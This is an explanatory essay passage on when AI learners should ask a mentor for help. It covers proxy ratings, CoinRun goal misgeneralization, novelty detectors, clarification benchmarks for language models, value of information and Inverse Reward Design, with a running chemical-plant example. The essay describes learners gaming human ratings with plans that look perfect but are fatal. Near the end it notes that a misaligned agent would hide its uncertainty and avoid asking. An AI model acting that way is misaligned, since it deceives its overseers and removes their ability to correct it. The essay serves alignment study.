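All these mentors show or state an answer. Many AI systems learn instead from people who rate what the system has done. A learner that maximises those ratings is maximising a new proxy payoff, which has the same problems as the old one. Suppose the engineer rates each shift by reading its log. Shifts on B have fewer alarms, so they get better ratings. When asked to run the plant, the same engineer chooses A because they have seen the state of the pipes, which the log doesn't record.

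Cohen and Hutter point out a similar risk in relying on a mentor to step in when something looks dangerous. Some disasters require a complicated sequence of actions. We can trust a mentor not to carry out such a sequence by accident, but the mentor may not recognise when a learner has begun one.

As in best-of-N sampling, the more plans a learner can submit for rating, the more likely it is to end up with a fatal one that looks perfect to the engineer, who would probably never have thought of it. But a mentor can only show what they are able to do, while people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves.

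### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a learner asks for help at the right moment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When it was placed randomly in the tests, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the wall on the right. It had learned to reach the wall, which had worked just as well in training.

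The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move and then handed back control. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels.

The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do, for instance when even its most likely move had a low probability. All five measures of uncertainty they tried led to better results than no help. But the agent asked mostly at the wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin, the only thing that had changed since training.

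They then tried Deep-SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a neural network to fit the training observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores new observations by their distance from its centre. The detector did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures when given the game's images, but clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of them. An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, beat all five uncertainty measures and did about as well as the novelty detectors.

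Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for when to ask for help directly on the test levels, to find out how much better an agent could do. This would rarely be possible in practice. Both rules did far better than the other methods, but they led the agent to ask at different times.

| What the rule sees | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
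| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Under the rule that used the image, the agent asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. Under the other rule, it asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, because the agent never needed it to earn its reward. A detector that relies on this representation can't register that the coin has moved.

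Plaut summarises a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor, once asked for help, takes over for the rest of the level. The baseline agent decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Agents did best with either of two simple rules: asking when the most likely move had a low probability, or asking with a fixed probability at each step. More sophisticated detectors, including Deep-SVDD, did not beat the baseline.

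Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works because an agent that has played for a long time without finishing has probably missed the coin and has probably asked by then. But Plaut notes that this helps only because running to the wall is harmless. If the wall killed the agent, many of its requests would come too late.

At the chemical plant, asking the engineer at random times would help very little. Suppose a controller runs on B and asks in a random 10% of rounds, without learning from the answers. It still spends about 900 of 1,000 rounds on B, so its chance of survival rises only from 37% to 41%.

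Some detectors for robots do better than this. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a detector on examples of when a robot needed help. In familiar conditions, it caught 70% of those moments, and 78% of its requests were justified. A method based on the robot model's own uncertainty caught 80%, but only 43% of its requests were justified. Missing 30% of those moments may be acceptable when the robot might drop something, but not when it could kill someone.

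*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for novelty in the robot policy's internal representation and argues that this predicts failure better than novelty in the raw images. But as CoinRun shows, an internal representation can leave out the one change that matters. The method also looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, since robots can often cope with a single one. Waiting for several would be too late if the first wrong move were fatal.

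### Whether language models ask

For an agent built on a language model, the unfamiliar element is often a gap in the user's instructions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises several tests of whether such agents ask about such gaps. In one test, ten models consistently asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents that used software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Models struggled to ask good questions even when they noticed that a request was ambiguous.

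A model could pass a naive test by asking about everything, so newer benchmarks also include tasks that need no question. *AgentAbstain* pairs tasks in which the agent should hold back with versions in which it should act. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes a detail from half of its tasks, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks about one of these tasks, it gets the full instruction and carries on. *AM-Bench* (October 2026) compares both models and harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and user.

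*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark of 285 incomplete tasks on which models used widely different strategies for asking. It also cites Plaut and colleagues as proving that agents must ask at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. This overstates their result, because their algorithm can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) provides the case most like a misleading payoff. It gives agents data-science tasks that leave unclear what to predict or which measure to optimise. An agent that guesses wrong still produces a program that runs without errors. The program scores badly only on the measure the user had in mind, so nothing prompts the agent to ask for clarification.

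A model could use its own confidence to decide when to ask for help. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and looked at the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities did not reliably match how often the answers were right, and the match was no better in more capable models. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, especially in more capable models.

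Badly calibrated probabilities can still be useful for deciding when to ask for help. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. A rule to ask for help whenever the probability is below 0.85 would catch every error. Designers would have to find that threshold by testing, which is difficult if the errors are rare and irreparable.

### What a question is worth

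A learner that notices something unfamiliar may still have no reason to ask for guidance. If it chooses actions by their expected payoff, asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what it does.

Suppose the controller must choose setting A or B for the coming month. B is worth 100,000 dollars more than A if the alarm payoff is a correct guide, but a million dollars less if the payoff is misleading, because of the risk of an explosion. The controller assigns probability $p$ to the payoff being misleading. Without asking, it can choose A and gain nothing extra, or choose B and gain $(1-p) \times 100{,}000 - p \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars on average. If it asks an engineer who always knows the answer, it chooses B only when B is right, and gains $(1-p) \times 100{,}000$ dollars on average. The value of asking is this amount minus the average gain from the better choice without asking.

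| Chance that the payoff is misleading | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 |
| 1% | B | 10,000 dollars |
| 10% | A | 90,000 dollars |
| 50% | A | 50,000 dollars |
| 100% | A | 0 |

A controller that is certain of its payoff gains nothing by asking the engineer, so it won't ask if asking costs anything. With 10% doubt, it would pay up to 90,000 dollars for an answer. If the engineer were right only 80% of the time, the answer would still be worth 52,000 dollars. But the supervisor who watches only the alarms would always say B, so the supervisor's answer is worth nothing.

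How much an agent learns from an answer can differ from how much it gains. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer moves the model's belief towards the user's true goal. By that standard, the controller has more reason to ask when its doubt is 50% than when it is 10%, because the answer changes its belief more. But the answer is worth almost twice as much money at 10%, so an agent that has to avoid catastrophe should also consider what is at stake.

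### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers need a way to give a learner the right amount of doubt about its payoff. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the learner treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. The strength of this evidence depends on the situations the designer had in mind.

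They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations. Let $V$ be the true value, in those situations, of the behaviour that a stated reward $\tilde r$ produces. A designer whose true goal is $r^*$ then chooses $\tilde r$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,b\,V},$$

where $b$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The learner applies Bayes' rule to work back from the stated reward to the probable goal.

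Suppose the designers of the plant could have written either an alarm payoff or a survival payoff, and the controller starts with a 50% probability that they care about alarms and a 50% probability that they care about survival. They wrote the alarm payoff while using a simulator in which every danger set off an alarm. Both payoffs would have produced the same behaviour in that simulator, so the designers' choice is no evidence of which they care about, and the controller should still give survival a probability of 50%.

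If the simulator had included the part of the plant without sensors, the alarm payoff would be stronger evidence of what the designers wanted. Designers who wanted survival would have got a value of, say, 1 from the survival payoff and 0 from the alarm payoff. With $b = 3$, they would have written the alarm payoff only about 5% of the time. If designers who cared about alarms would have written the survival payoff equally rarely, the controller should assign a probability of about 5% to the designers having wanted survival.

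Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer wrote a reward for maps with dirt and grass, but the test maps also contained lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot could not tell whether lava was good or bad. It planned for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible and avoided the lava, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally might go straight through. The method still helped when the robot saw each square as a list of 50 numbers and could not identify lava directly. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

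A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unexpected good outcomes, such as finding a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. Their method also requires the robot to consider at least one reward close to the true one. For example, a controller that considers only different ways of counting alarms will never infer that its designers care about survival.

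*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions for the designer. The learner offers a small set of reward functions and asks which is best, choosing the set whose answer it expects to be most informative. In the paper's example, Alice designs an assistant that books flights. She dislikes stops and would pay 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because none of her tests involve a bad one. The assistant asks her to choose between a reward that would book a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would book an 8-dollar daytime flight. She chooses the daytime flight, and the assistant learns about a preference her original reward left out.

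In simulations with up to a million candidate rewards, the learner asked 20 questions and often identified the true reward exactly. But the simulated designers answered using the same formula the learner used to interpret their answers. Real people may make other kinds of mistakes. And a designer who doesn't know that B is dangerous can't reveal it, however well the learner chooses its questions.

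### Whether a reward can be settled in advance

In a research agenda, Plaut argues that no reward function that designers write or train in advance can cover every new situation. A robot that encounters its first vase can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would matter. More varied training could include vases, but the robot may still encounter things that didn't exist when its designers trained it. There would be too few people to supervise every action, and they would often react too slowly. An AI supervisor might also go wrong in new situations. Plaut concludes that agents should recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

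This argument is strongest for a robot that knows only what it saw in training. A language model has read that people mind having their vases broken, which is the kind of knowledge Thorstad had in mind. But it may not know whether the owner was about to throw a particular vase away. Designers could also set a general goal in advance, such as "do what the owner wants", but the agent would still have to find out what the owner wants.

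Plaut acknowledges that the agenda doesn't cover some failures, including those already present in training. The plant's alarm payoff is one of these, because it ranks A and B wrongly even in the most ordinary rounds. A controller that relied on this payoff and asked for guidance only in unfamiliar situations would use B without asking once the plant became familiar.

One objection is that asking for help becomes impractical when there are many agents and few people. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a controller that plays one round per hour. At the rates Plaut and colleagues calculate for a million rounds, the controllers would together ask about 32 questions an hour if each had one gauge, and about 530 if each had ten. Plaut replies that in high-stakes settings people shouldn't deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise. But commercial pressure may lead people to deploy them anyway,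 so the agenda also includes work on caution without outside help.

Another objection is that the agent may not cooperate. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for guidance. The proposal is meant for use in training, not for catching a misaligned agent after deployment. If developers make the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has an incentive to ask.

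That incentive lasts only as long as the uncertainty. In the monthly choice between A and B, suppose a question costs 200 dollars of the engineer's time. The controller stops asking once its estimate of the chance that its payoff is misleading falls below 0.02%. If the estimate mistakenly falls below that threshold, for instance because the controller's set of possible goals omits the right one, it will choose B without consulting the engineer.
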